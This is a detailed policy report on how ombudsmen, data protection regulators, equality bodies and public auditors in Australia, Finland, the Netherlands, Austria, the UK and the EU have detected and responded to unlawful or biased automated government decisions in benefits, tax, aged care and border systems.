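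The missing reason was an individual failure, but the software would have made the same mistake for anyone whose file had the same gap. The Ombudsman found that the department had acted unlawfully and unreasonably, and made six recommendations. Four concerned apologies and compensation for Mr D, and two were for the department to review how it records tribunal rulings, why the correction took so long, and whether its automated decisions have enough safeguards.

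The department agreed to all six recommendations, but on the last it promised a review of "action taken in response to the error", which is narrower than a review of the safeguards. None of the recommendations was to look for other people in Mr D's position. The department could have done so by listing the visas that the software cancelled after a "no jurisdiction" entry and reading the tribunal's reasons in each case.

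Anderson advised all Australian public service agencies to accept that an automated result could be wrong and to check it if someone raises a serious question. Following this advice would have saved Mr D two months' wages. But only Home Affairs had recommendations to answer, and the report came out almost two years after the software cancelled his visa.

### When the law changed and the software did not

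Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises unemployed people who don't meet the conditions of their benefit, such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia, which pays benefits, runs the penalties. People collect demerits, and those with enough of them enter a "penalty zone". If a person failed a third time there without a reasonable excuse, Services Australia previously had to cancel their benefit for at least four weeks.

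In April 2022 an amendment replaced "must" with "may", so officials now had to decide whether cancelling a payment was the right response even if the person had no reasonable excuse. Someone who missed a morning appointment but came in that afternoon, for example, might deserve more leniency than someone who never came. But the software wasn't changed, and it still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, before anyone could decide whether cancellation was appropriate.

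The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that these 985 cancellations, affecting 964 people, were unlawful. The missing step made each decision unlawful, even for people who would have lost the benefit anyway. Recipients could not have known this from the letter, but the Ombudsman's investigators could see it by comparing the statute with the process.

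The investigators also worked out how the mistake happened. The department's policy team thought the amendment merely described existing practice, and assumed the lawyers drafting it knew about the automation. The lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording required. In April 2021, Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and described a meeting as "critically important". Four days later the department told it again that nothing would change, and the investigators found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again.

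Quality checks missed the flaw for a similar reason. Testers compared the software with the department's business rules, which contained the same mistake, and the department could not show that anyone had compared the software with the law. Services Australia's checkers looked for decisions the legislation did not support, but they too believed the automatic cancellations were lawful.

The Ombudsman did not discover the flaw, as the dates show.

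| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2022 | The law changes and the software stays the same |
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers advising on another matter notice the problem |
| March 2024 | The department receives draft legal advice |
| 4 July 2024 | The department pauses the cancellations without announcing it |
| 27 November 2024 | The department tells the Ombudsman's office |
| 4 February 2025 | The Ombudsman announces an own-initiative investigation |
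| August 2025 | The Ombudsman publishes the first report |
| December 2025 | The Ombudsman publishes the second report |

If the cancellations were spread evenly over time, about 350 came after the lawyers' warning. The Ombudsman criticised this delay and said the department should have told his office in July 2024 instead of waiting until the end of the year. He had the power to investigate the scheme at any time from its launch in 2018, when advocacy groups were already warning about its automation. But 985 cancellations over 27 months come to about 36 a month across Australia, and few people would have complained about a missing step they didn't know about.

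The Ombudsman also found a failure that benefit appeals were unlikely to address. The 2022 law required the department's secretary to set rules protecting people who use digital employment services, including rules on bias and transparency. More than three years later, she had not done so. The department said it was waiting for a government-wide approach to automation, but the Ombudsman replied that temporary rules would have been better than none.

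The two agencies accepted the seven recommendations. The department had already commissioned the consultants Deloitte to examine the software. Deloitte finished its review in June 2025 and could not give assurance that the software's decisions were sound. This finding covered far more of the system than the 964 cancellations, and it came from a technical review that the Ombudsman's office did not carry out.

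### Paying people back

The department reviewed each of the 964 cases and offered compensation only to people who, in its view, would have kept their payments if an official had made a proper decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found this approach neither fair nor reasonable. By 1 December 2025 the department had recommended payments for 651 people, and 604 had received a total of $872,964, an average of about $1,445 each.

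People the department turned down had to supply evidence about their circumstances up to three years earlier. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a second claim. The first letter did not say when the cancellation had happened. The Ombudsman thought the department should have asked people about all their losses, including stress, before deciding what to pay. In February 2025, seven months after the department had paused these cancellations, Services Australia was still warning people that they could lose their payments.

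The second report also contains figures that no individual claimant could have produced. First Nations people made up 46% of those whose payments the agencies had unlawfully cancelled, almost three times their average share of the employment service's users (16%). The automatic cancellation cannot have created this gap by itself, because the software cancelled payments for everyone who reached that stage. To find where the gap arose, an investigator would need to compare how often each group received demerits, entered the penalty zone and had an excuse accepted.

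Private companies that help people find work issue many of the demerits. The Ombudsman found that reviewers overturned a large share of these companies' decisions, and that the department made too little use of this information. He recommended that it analyse the overturned decisions and share the lessons with the companies. In the three months to September 2024, 61% of Services Australia's findings that someone could not meet their conditions relied on information the person had only just disclosed.

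Both reports concentrated on one kind of cancellation. The second mentions concerns about another kind, in which people lost payments for not getting back in touch within four weeks. It cites a Guardian analysis that put the number of people with illegal cancellations at more than 300,000. The Ombudsman asked the department to apply his recommendations when it corrected those cases. An own-initiative power lets an ombudsman choose the scope of an investigation, and a narrow scope can leave out most of the people affected.

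On the day the second report was published, the department accepted the recommendations that concerned it (DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025)). The government announced $44 million, largely for human decision-makers, but welfare advocates criticised its response (The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026)). In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, DEWR promises to remove automation where the law requires it. It also says compensation will focus on people "most likely to have experienced detriment", so the department will still judge who lost out.

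### The aged-care algorithm

In Australia, an assessor interviews an older person who needs care and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. The tool then sets the person's funding level using an algorithm that the national audit office's page *Aged care single assessment system* describes as rules-based. Another algorithm sets priority for support at home. The government has removed assessors' ability to override the result.

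The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) records that the Ombudsman announced the investigation in April 2026. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), from a charity for people with motor neurone disease, warned that the inquiry could miss the central issue if it examined only complaints and not the algorithm. Reviewers had already confirmed 92 assessments and changed or set aside 132, according to Aged Care Guide. People withdrew another 215 review requests, and 102 had no legal standing.

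The Ombudsman published his report on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) describes his finding that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Assessors could not change a result they thought clinically wrong, and the public could not find out how answers determined funding. He said that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". The department had also not followed two Robodebt Royal Commission recommendations, on explaining automated decisions and having a body to audit them.

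This finding is valuable because the law prevented assessors from substituting their own judgement, and a court would have had to apply that law.

But the investigation did not test whether the algorithm gave clinically correct results, or estimate how many people it had placed at the wrong level. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that the tool combines 11 separate assessments, each with its own error rate. If each were wrong for one person in 20, independently of the others, about 43% of people (1 − 0.95¹¹) would have at least one error, although many of those errors would be too small to change their funding.

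Testing the algorithm would require clinicians to assess a random sample of people without seeing its results. Two clinicians would need to assess each person, because clinicians also disagree with one another. If the two disagreed about 20% of the sample and the algorithm's results differed from each clinician's for about 35%, the algorithm would be adding errors of its own. The direction of the differences would then show whether it systematically underfunds people, which no single assessment can show.

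The department answered that it had run 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and had used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to refine the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. On 6 October, 20 days before the report, the department published information about the algorithm that sets funding levels. The Ombudsman welcomed this but did not yet know whether outside experts could reproduce the results.

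His most important recommendation was for a law allowing officials to substitute their own decision when the tool's result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation, which does not commit it to act, and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms to report in the first half of that year.

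Parliament may go further. Opposition senator Anne Ruston has introduced a bill to restore the override. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee also called in November 2026 for immediate legislation to let assessors overrule the algorithm.

### Finland's automated tax decisions

In Finland, an ombudsman's criticism contributed to a general law on automation. In November 2019 the Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman, Maija Sakslin, examined the tax authority's use of software to decide tax matters without an official's involvement. She concluded that the practice lacked the precise legal basis the constitution requires. It was also unclear which official was accountable for an automated decision, although the constitution makes officials responsible for the lawfulness of their acts.

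Her objections applied to every automated decision, including the accurate ones, so she did not need to show that any tax bill was wrong. A taxpayer who appealed, by contrast, would normally have argued about the amount. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee had raised similar concerns about automation that year, so her decision added to existing pressure.

New rules took effect on 1 May 2023, almost three and a half years later. They allow full automation only when a decision needs no individual judgement, or when an official has already made that judgement. The software must follow rules that people wrote in advance, which excludes statistical models. Agencies must tell people when a decision was automated, and people who don't get what they asked for must generally be able to have a human reconsider the decision for free. Agencies must also document and test these systems and name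 who is responsible for them.

Under these rules, Australia's automatic benefit cancellations would have become unlawful when "must" changed to "may", because the new wording required individual judgement. But the cancellations were already unlawful even without them, and the agencies did not notice. The Finnish testing duty might have helped if somebody had tested the software against the statute. The rules apply to decisions, so a score that only selects people for a fraud check may fall outside them.

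### The Dutch childcare report of 2017

The Dutch national ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, published *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("Fair play, not power play") in August 2017. It found that the Tax Authority had stopped payments to the 232 Eindhoven families before looking properly at each family's evidence, and had left their objections unanswered long after the legal deadline.

When the report came out, the Council of State was still upholding the all-or-nothing rule, over which van Zutphen had little influence. Dutch law requires the ombudsman to respect the legal reasoning in court rulings, so he could call the treatment of the families unfair but could not tell the Tax Authority that the courts had misread the law.

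The report also covered only one group, and later inquiries found that the Tax Authority had treated families in other fraud investigations the same way. Investigators who started from stopped payments also had no particular reason to look for the biased risk model. Parents received large-scale compensation only after members of parliament and journalists had turned the affair into a national scandal.

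### How many recommendations agencies carry out

Agencies fully accepted 69 of the 75 recommendations (92%) in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's 15 investigation reports from July 2021 to October 2024, according to its *Actions Speak* (2024). They also accepted all 13 of its less formal suggestions.

In earlier follow-ups, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that agencies had fully or partly carried out most of the recommendations they accepted. The count was 54 of 55 for reports from 2017 to 2019 (*Did they do what they said they would?*, 2020) and 67 of 73, or 92%, for 2019 to 2021 (*Did they do what they said they would?*, 2022).

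The latest figure looks much worse, largely because most assessments were unfinished. Of the 153 recommendations and suggestions that the office was monitoring up to October 2024, agencies had fully or partly carried out 44, or 29%. The office had not finished assessing about 95 others, and about 14 more were in progress. In the nine investigations where it had finished checking, agencies had carried out 36 recommendations fully and 8 partly, and had ignored none. That result overstates compliance, because the office can close a review sooner when the agency has done the work.

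Agencies can take years to carry out an ombudsman's recommendations. The Department of Veterans' Affairs may have taken until March 2024, when the Ombudsman closed the file, to complete two recommendations from a 2018 investigation. By contrast, the agency that runs Australia's disability insurance scheme accepted 12 of 14 recommendations on assistive technology and carried out all 12, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *NDIA implements Ombudsman's assistive technology recommendations* (2026).

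Selection makes acceptance rates a poor measure of influence, just as it makes overturn rates a poor measure of accuracy. The office chooses what to recommend, and it says it aims for reasonable recommendations because agencies are unlikely to accept unrealistic ones. An ombudsman who asked only for apologies and better training could have every recommendation accepted. In the aged-care case, the department did not agree to the recommendation that would have changed the most decisions. Carrying out a recommendation may also fail to help the people affected. After agencies had accepted the Ombudsman's recommendations on income apportionment, Parliament retrospectively made the unlawful method lawful.

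### The duty to assist

An ombudsman who can't give orders has to persuade agencies, which is easier with good working relationships, but these can become too close. While under investigation, the employment department asked the Ombudsman's office to comment on its draft compensation plan. The office commented in general terms but declined to endorse the plan. It later found the plan unfair, and would have had to criticise its own advice if it had endorsed it.

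The bigger problem during Robodebt was that officials withheld documents from the Ombudsman's office and misled it. The Royal Commission proposed a legal duty on agencies and their staff to use their "best endeavours" to assist an Ombudsman's investigation. Right to Know's *Documents released under the Freedom of Information Act 1982* sets out this proposal and a further power to obtain information, modelled on the auditor-general's. The Commission also wanted each agency's legal division to oversee its replies to the Ombudsman. Parliament enacted a duty to assist in 2025.

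Before then, an official could answer the Ombudsman's exact question without mentioning an awkward document. A duty of best endeavours should make that harder to defend, because an official who omits legal advice they know contradicts the agency's position is plainly not assisting.

The Commission's proposal applied to investigations that were already under way. The employment department knew of its problem for 14 months before it told the Ombudsman, and during that time there was no investigation to assist. The first report on the framework only recommended that the department alert the Ombudsman promptly. Parliament could close this gap by requiring agencies to notify the Ombudsman whenever they receive legal advice that an automated system may be unlawful.

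The duty also doesn't give the office expertise it lacks. During Robodebt, for example, the office did without outside legal advice. In 2026 it had the power to demand records of the aged-care assessments, but it did not test the algorithm's results. It could hire clinicians and statisticians to test them, or recommend that the department pay for an independent test and publish the data.

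## Regulators of data protection, equality and AI

A data protection authority, which enforces the rules on how organisations use personal information, can order an agency to switch off a piece of software, whereas an ombudsman can only recommend it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on which British data protection law is also based, the authority can investigate without a complaint, enter an agency's premises and demand data and documents. If it finds a breach, it can order the agency to change or stop what it is doing, and in many countries it can also fine the agency.

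These powers are useful for finding failures that claimants can't see. In the invented fraud check with false alarm rates of 3% and 9%, a regulator could demand the records of everyone who was scored, including people who were never flagged. But the regulator also oversees hospitals, banks and shops, so it needs some reason to look at the housing agency.

### What data protection law requires

The GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. National law can authorise exceptions if it includes safeguards. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rule by having an official approve each result. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, it held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on the score when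 deciding.

The general rules of data protection law apply whether or not an official took part in a decision. An agency needs a legal basis for using personal data, may use only what is necessary, and must keep the data accurate and treat people fairly. Before it uses data in a way likely to carry a high risk, it must write an impact assessment that sets out the risks and how it will reduce them.

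A data protection authority does not enforce benefit law. It might call the cleaner's underpaid benefit inaccurate data, but it would not normally interpret the housing statute's rule on the first $100. In the Dutch childcare scandal, the data protection authority had no say over the all-or-nothing rule that the courts were upholding.

### Nationality in the Dutch childcare checks

In April 2017 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), received a tip that the Tax Authority was keeping spreadsheets of Dutch parents' second nationalities and might be using nationality to choose whom to check. According to the AP's July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the AP asked for an explanation, and the Tax Authority replied by letter that it held no data on second nationalities and did not select parents for extra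 checks by nationality.

The first statement was wrong. The population register had listed Dutch citizens' second nationalities until 2014, and the Tax Authority still had the old entries. The second statement left out that the Tax Authority's risk model had since 2013 included an indicator for whether a parent was Dutch. According to the junior finance minister's answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Omtzigt* (2020), officials preparing the letter had asked one another whether they needed, and were allowed, to record nationality in one fraud investigation. Nobody followed this up, and the letter did not mention it. The minister regretted the false picture but found no sign that anyone had created it deliberately.

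The investigation stopped, then resumed in November 2018 because parents, their representatives and members of parliament kept raising the issue. On 25 April 2019 inspectors visited the benefits office in Utrecht, demanded documents, looked at the computer systems and questioned staff. The director corrected both statements in her interview that day. The power to inspect in person mattered because a written question had produced a false answer that stood for 21 months.

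The data protection authority concluded that the Tax Authority had broken the law in three ways. It had kept records of second nationalities that it did not need, used nationality in the risk model, and used nationality to look for organised fraud. Both uses of nationality were also discriminatory, because the Tax Authority could not justify treating people differently on that basis. The inspectors also set out to examine whether the checks broke the rule on solely automated decisions, but the violations they reported were of the general rules on necessity and fairness.

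The investigation went far beyond checking paperwork, but its conclusion did not depend on comparing false alarm rates. Nationality was an explicit input to the model, so the data protection authority only had to decide whether the Tax Authority could justify using it. The government later noted in an answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the data protection authority could not establish racial discrimination. The investigation also covered only childcare benefit. The model for rent benefit used the same indicator until April 2019, six months after the Tax Authority had removed it from the childcare model.

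In December 2021, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined the Tax Authority €2.75 million for discriminatory data processing. The fine was a record for the AP, which set aside its usual limit of €1 million per breach, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing*. Four months later, the AP fined the Tax Authority another €3.7 million for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Over more than six years, the Tax Authority had put 270,000 people on the list, often wrongly (AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022)).

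### The student grant checks

Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant. From 2012 to 2023 the student finance agency, DUO, used a risk score to select students it suspected of still living at home (Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection*). Students scored higher if they were in vocational education, younger, or registered close to their parents' home (PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach*, 2024). None of these criteria mentions origin, so a problem would be harder to spot in the formula than if it had included a nationality indicator.

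Some lawyers became suspicious because of who their clients were. One of them, Van der Ham, asked DUO for the risk profile and never received it. The judge thought it was a legitimate question but cleared Van der Ham's client, which left the lawyer no case in which to pursue it. He later regretted not taking it further, according to DutchNews' *Student finance body ignored signs of ethnic profiling* (2023). DUO said it had not acted on warnings because it had never received an official complaint about discrimination, although one student had filed a complaint in 2021.

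In June 2023 the broadcaster NOS and the investigative website Investico spoke to 32 lawyers who had represented accused students over ten years and pooled their cases, which no official body had done. Of the 376 cases, 97% involved students with ethnic minority roots, DutchNews.nl reported. The lawyers had handled about 12 cases each on average, enough to feel uneasy but too few to prove much.

Even 376 cases could not prove discrimination, because some groups may be more likely to hire a lawyer, just as some are more likely to complain. If a quarter of grant recipients had minority roots and the checks were unbiased, they could make up 97% of the cases only by being nearly four times as likely as the average accused student to go to one of these lawyers. That is possible if the lawyers worked mainly in certain neighbourhoods, but it is unlikely enough to justify an investigation.

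The data protection authority opened an inquiry about two weeks after the reports, according to Erasmus Magazine's *DUO to be investigated by Data Protection Authority* (2023). The education ministry also commissioned the consultancy PwC to examine the checks, and DUO commissioned the non-profit Algorithm Audit. In March 2024 PwC found that the checks had indirectly discriminated against students from ethnic minorities (DutchNews' *Student finance group Duo did discriminate in fraud probes* (2024)). Indirect discrimination means that a neutral-looking rule puts one group at a disadvantage without a good reason. Algorithm Audit at first drew no conclusion because it needed the national statistics office's figures on students' migration backgrounds. Its later data study supported PwC's finding (Algorithm Audit's *DUO CUB*).

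The authority's own report followed on 11 November 2024 (DataGuidance's *Netherlands*). It found that DUO had no objective justification for its criteria and had never evaluated whether the algorithm worked. By then the ministry had known about the disparity for eight months, so the regulator mainly contributed the legal conclusion that DUO had used the data unlawfully. The government has since cancelled all penalties and repayment demands related to student finance fraud, according to Erasmus Magazine's *DUO must re-examine the processing of personal data*.

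The system had been running for 11 years when the journalists published their figures. Amnesty International's *Roekeloze risicoprofilering* (2024) criticises the lack of proactive supervision and the courts' failure to look into the profiling themselves.

### Austria's ban on jobseeker scores

In Austria the regulator stepped in before a system had spread nationwide. The public employment service, the AMS, planned to use a statistical model to sort unemployed people by their chances of finding work and concentrate its more expensive support on those with middling chances. A description of the model published in 2018 showed that being a woman or having a disability lowered a person's score. Critics called this discrimination, and the AMS replied that the model reflected the labour market as it was.

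In August 2020 the data protection authority ordered the AMS not to use the model from January 2021, mainly because the AMS had no sufficient legal basis for this kind of profiling. The authority therefore did not need to prove that any score was wrong. The AMS appealed, and in December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban, partly because counsellors would make the final decisions.

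Three years later the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment. Following the SCHUFA ruling, it said that the score itself could be an automated decision if counsellors' decisions depended heavily on it, and that the lower court had to examine whether they did. This requires evidence of what counsellors do when they disagree with the score, because an official instruction that they remain free to disagree would not show whether they do so in practice.

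Banning a system before it is in full use can prevent harm that later compensation only partly repairs. But if the ban is challenged, the regulator has to defend it without any record of wrong decisions, and in Austria the courts spent three years considering whether the rule applied.

### Equality duties and the British child benefit checks

Data protection authorities share this work with equality regulators. In Britain, public bodies must consider how their policies affect people of different races, sexes and other protected groups, a duty the police in *Bridges* had not met. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can assess whether a public body meets this duty and issue a notice requiring it to comply. Agencies usually record how they considered these effects in an equality impact assessment, which is only useful if it describes the system they actually run.

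Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), wrote one for its checks on child benefit. Parents who move abroad generally lose this benefit, and many forget to report the move or choose not to. HMRC began comparing claims with Home Office travel data, which record what passengers booked, not whether they left. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first looked for evidence that the parent was still working in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC then suspended payments to the remaining parents and asked them to prove where they lived. It found 61% of them ineligible.

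The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how the process changed before HMRC expanded it in August 2025. Experienced staff were not available, and HMRC thought the employment check too difficult for temporary staff, so a workshop of working-level officials moved the check to the end of the process. The letter to parents who had travelled to European countries grew from six pages to 14, with over 70 questions. The Home Office's search also went back five years instead of one. Nobody had planned this, and HMRC noticed only after the checks had begun.

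HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries. The auditors calculated that 38% of the cases were ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot on a similar basis, and that 59%, about 14,000 families, were either eligible or removed because of employment records. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reports a higher figure of more than 17,000 wrong suspensions. Many were in Northern Ireland, where people often fly out from a local airport and come home through Dublin, so the data showed them leaving but not returning.

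Sharna Vincent's family booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 and cancelled it because of a serious illness. HMRC wrote to her about it in October 2025 (The Detail's *Calls for inquiry*). The pilot's one-year search would probably have missed her booking.

The equality impact assessment had predicted a small administrative burden for honest claimants. It did not protect them from the later changes, because nobody with authority over the whole scheme had to approve those changes or reassess the risks. A cross-government board had approved the data sharing, but its remit did not cover how HMRC used the matches, and HMRC did not have to report the changes to the board.

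Parents and journalists raised the alarm. The Detail, a Northern Irish news site, and the Guardian published families' accounts, and HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October 2025. It apologised, restored payments and later began giving parents a month to reply before suspending any payments. The National Audit Office opened its investigation after the press reports.

Open Rights Group, a campaign organisation, told Parliament that politicians' criticism was welcome but had come after the harm and would not prevent the next failure. It pointed to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), whose job is to enforce UK data protection law. Treating an unused plane ticket as a sign of emigration may breach that law's accuracy rule.

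### Faulty records at the UK border

The ICO applied that rule to another government system in November 2026. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) concerns Helios, which the Home Office introduced in October 2024 to supply border officers with watchlist records. A dedicated team had corrected mistakes in the old system in real time, but only the body that had supplied a record to Helios could change it, and staff had no proper way to report a mistake. The Home Office told them to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify whose record was wrong.

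Border staff noticed the errors immediately and in the first ten days sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records. The Home Office took more than a year to set up a temporary reporting system. By March 2026 staff had used it to report over 6,500 incidents, and the Home Office had removed around 5,000 incorrect records.

Inaccurate records led officers to detain people wrongly for extra checks. The ICO's findings are about the Home Office's procedures. The errors lasted because a procedure was missing, and one traveller's complaint would probably have corrected only one record. The ICO's announcement does not estimate how many travellers were affected, which would be a serious gap if the aim were compensation. The ICO issued a reprimand, a formal criticism without a fine.

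### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI as "high-risk", including deciding who receives essential public benefits and when to reduce or reclaim them. Each country names market surveillance authorities to enforce the Act. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems that had been due to apply from 2 August 2026.

| Provision | What it does | Applies from |
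|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment (Article 27) | The agency assesses risks to people's rights before first using a system, and sends the results to the market surveillance authority | 2 December 2027 |
| Complaints (Article 85) | Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to that authority | 2 August 2026 |
| Explanations (Article 86) | People can ask what part the system played in a decision that seriously affects them | 2 August 2026 |
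| Access for rights bodies (Article 77) | Equality and data protection regulators can obtain documents about a system | 2 August 2026 |

The earlier dates have less effect than they appear to, because the rules on which systems count as high-risk, and what documents must exist about them, do not apply to benefit systems until December 2027. Until then, an agency could argue that nobody is yet entitled to an explanation, and an equality regulator may find few documents to request. Systems already in use by December 2027 have to comply only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

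From then on, the Act could fill some gaps. Its right to an explanation applies even when an official makes the final decision, whereas the GDPR's rule covers only solely automated decisions. If the documents don't show whether a system discriminates, a rights body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test, which could produce the false alarm rates that a complaint can't. Since the 2026 changes, rights bodies request documents through the same authority, though they keep any direct powers they have under other laws.

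Another of the 2026 changes may help more with disparities between groups. It allows organisations to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to strict safeguards. Algorithm Audit could not test the student grant checks until it had such data. But the provision does not require agencies to look for bias.

The Act will also not cover some of the failures in the best-known cases. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. That almost certainly excludes the missing $100 step and Robodebt's averaging, and probably the student grant score, with its three hand-picked criteria. GDPR and equality law apply to all of these wherever they are in force, so these older laws may matter more for public benefits than the Act.

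### Why regulators arrive late

The four formal investigations by data protection authorities took very different lengths of time.

| System | Who noticed first | Time taken | What the regulator mainly examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare checks | An informant | 3 years 3 months from the first tip to the report | Systems, files and staff |
| Dutch student grant checks | Students' lawyers | 16 months from opening the inquiry to the report | The criteria, their justification and their effect on groups |
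| Austrian jobseeker scores | Critics of the published model | About 2 years from publication to the ban | The legal basis |
| UK border records | Border staff | Almost 26 months from launch to the reprimand | Procedures for correcting mistakes |

The regulators had the legal power to inspect all four systems on their own initiative. In practice they depended on tips from lawyers, journalists or staff, just as a tribunal depends on appellants. But one tip can be enough, and the person who gives it need not be a victim or have a case. Journalists were particularly effective in the student grant affair because they could call 32 lawyers who had no reason to call each other. A regulator could do the same by asking legal aid lawyers every year which groups of clients they are seeing more of.

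Staffing limits how often regulators can inspect systems themselves. The childcare inquiry covered one benefit and took four written demands for information and two site visits. The authorities that will enforce the AI Act are in a weaker position, since member states were slow to set them up, which was one of the EU's reasons for postponing the rules. When agencies change their software after approval, as HMRC changed its process, a small regulator cannot keep up. Regulators might do better to test the results of a few randomly chosen systems each year than to read every impact assessment, because agencies write the assessments themselves, and with random testing each agency would know it could be tested.

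Fines are an awkward tool against government. The Dutch fine of €2.75 million is about 0.02% of the estimated €14 billion cost of compensating parents, and the €3.7 million fine comes to less than €14 per person on the blacklist. Neither sum went to the people affected. Enforcement Tracker's *Dutch Tax and Customs Administration* ranks the larger fine third among 398 GDPR fines in the public sector and education, but 99th among all 3,304 it records.

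The GDPR lets each country decide whether regulators can fine public bodies, and Austria does not allow it. The ICO can fine them, but since 2022 it has generally kept fines for the most serious public sector cases, arguing that they take money from public services. This is a reasonable argument, since a fine on the Home Office moves money within the state while the officials responsible lose nothing. It does not apply to an order to stop using a system, which costs the public little if the system is unlawful and immediately helps everyone it would have processed. A reprimand leaves the agency to decide how quickly to act, and at the border the agency had already taken a year.

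## Public auditors

Public auditors can start work without a complaint or a tip, and they can choose to examine a piece of software just because it affects a lot of people. The Dutch data protection authority, by contrast, looked into the childcare checks because someone had alerted it.

### How an audit works

Most national audit offices check every department's accounts each year, including whether it spent its money as the legislature intended. They also study selected programmes in depth to judge whether each achieves its aims at a reasonable cost. British auditors call these value-for-money studies. In the Netherlands, the yearly audit of each ministry covers spending, management and policy results together, as Irrgang (2021) explained in *Speech Ewout Irrgang, Vice-President Netherlands Court of Audit*.

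If auditors chose the invented housing agency, they would probably start with its controls, the procedures meant to prevent mistakes. They might ask who can change the program and whether anyone ever compared it with the statute. Then they would recalculate the benefits in a sample of files. If they worked from the statute, they would find the missing $100 step in the file of every working claimant in the sample, including people who had never complained.

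Auditors usually have strong powers to obtain documents, and the Robodebt Royal Commission wanted the Ombudsman to have similar ones. But auditors can only recommend changes, and they rely on the legislature to press for them. In Michigan, the head of an audited agency has 60 days to submit a plan for complying with the recommendations, with copies to legislative committees, according to the Michigan Office of the Auditor General's *Archive 2016*. The Office sometimes checks progress years later, as it did in *Michigan Integrated Tax Administration System* (2025).

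### Nine Dutch algorithms

In 2021 the Dutch government had no common list of basic requirements for its algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit drew one up with the help of government organisations. The court also concluded in *Understanding algorithms* (2021) that agencies designed their algorithms more around the government's interests than those of citizens.

The auditors then tested nine algorithms against the list. They chose algorithms that were in use, affected many people or businesses, and carried a high risk of misuse. The selection included both simple and complex software from different fields. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports that three passed.

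| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Decides whether someone is medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations | Passed |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks whether benefit payments are regular | Passed |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | Failed: no checks for bias |
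| Migration directorate | Checks whether a foreign national is already registered | Failed: no agreement with the supplier on who is responsible for what |
| National Office for Identity Data | Assesses the quality of passport photographs | Failed: the same problem, and the office could not verify the results itself |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Helps decide which businesses get COVID-19 support | Failed: weak IT controls |
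| Tax Authority's benefits department | Helps award rent benefit | Failed: weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Failed: weak IT controls |

Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data, so someone without permission could have corrupted or deleted records. No claimant would raise this on appeal, because it may not have harmed anyone yet.

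The police finding resembles the ruling in *Bridges*. The auditors found that nobody was checking the crime forecasts for bias, but they did not show that the forecasts were biased. Unlike the ruling, the finding did not require a campaigner to sue.

The audit mainly examined whether each organisation had its algorithm under control, and the published findings include no estimate of how many people received a wrong decision. An agency could restrict access to its program, document who was responsible for it and test it for bias, and still leave out a step that the statute requires.

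The minister responsible for digital government promised immediate action. The police and the migration service were less receptive, and the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) called their responses "particularly worrying". The auditors also warned against simply switching software off. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse.

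In October 2024 the auditors published another survey. Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that the government was using or had tested 433 AI systems and had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them. Only 5% were in the official public register. Progress since 2022 appears to have been slow, although the survey covered far more systems than the first audit.

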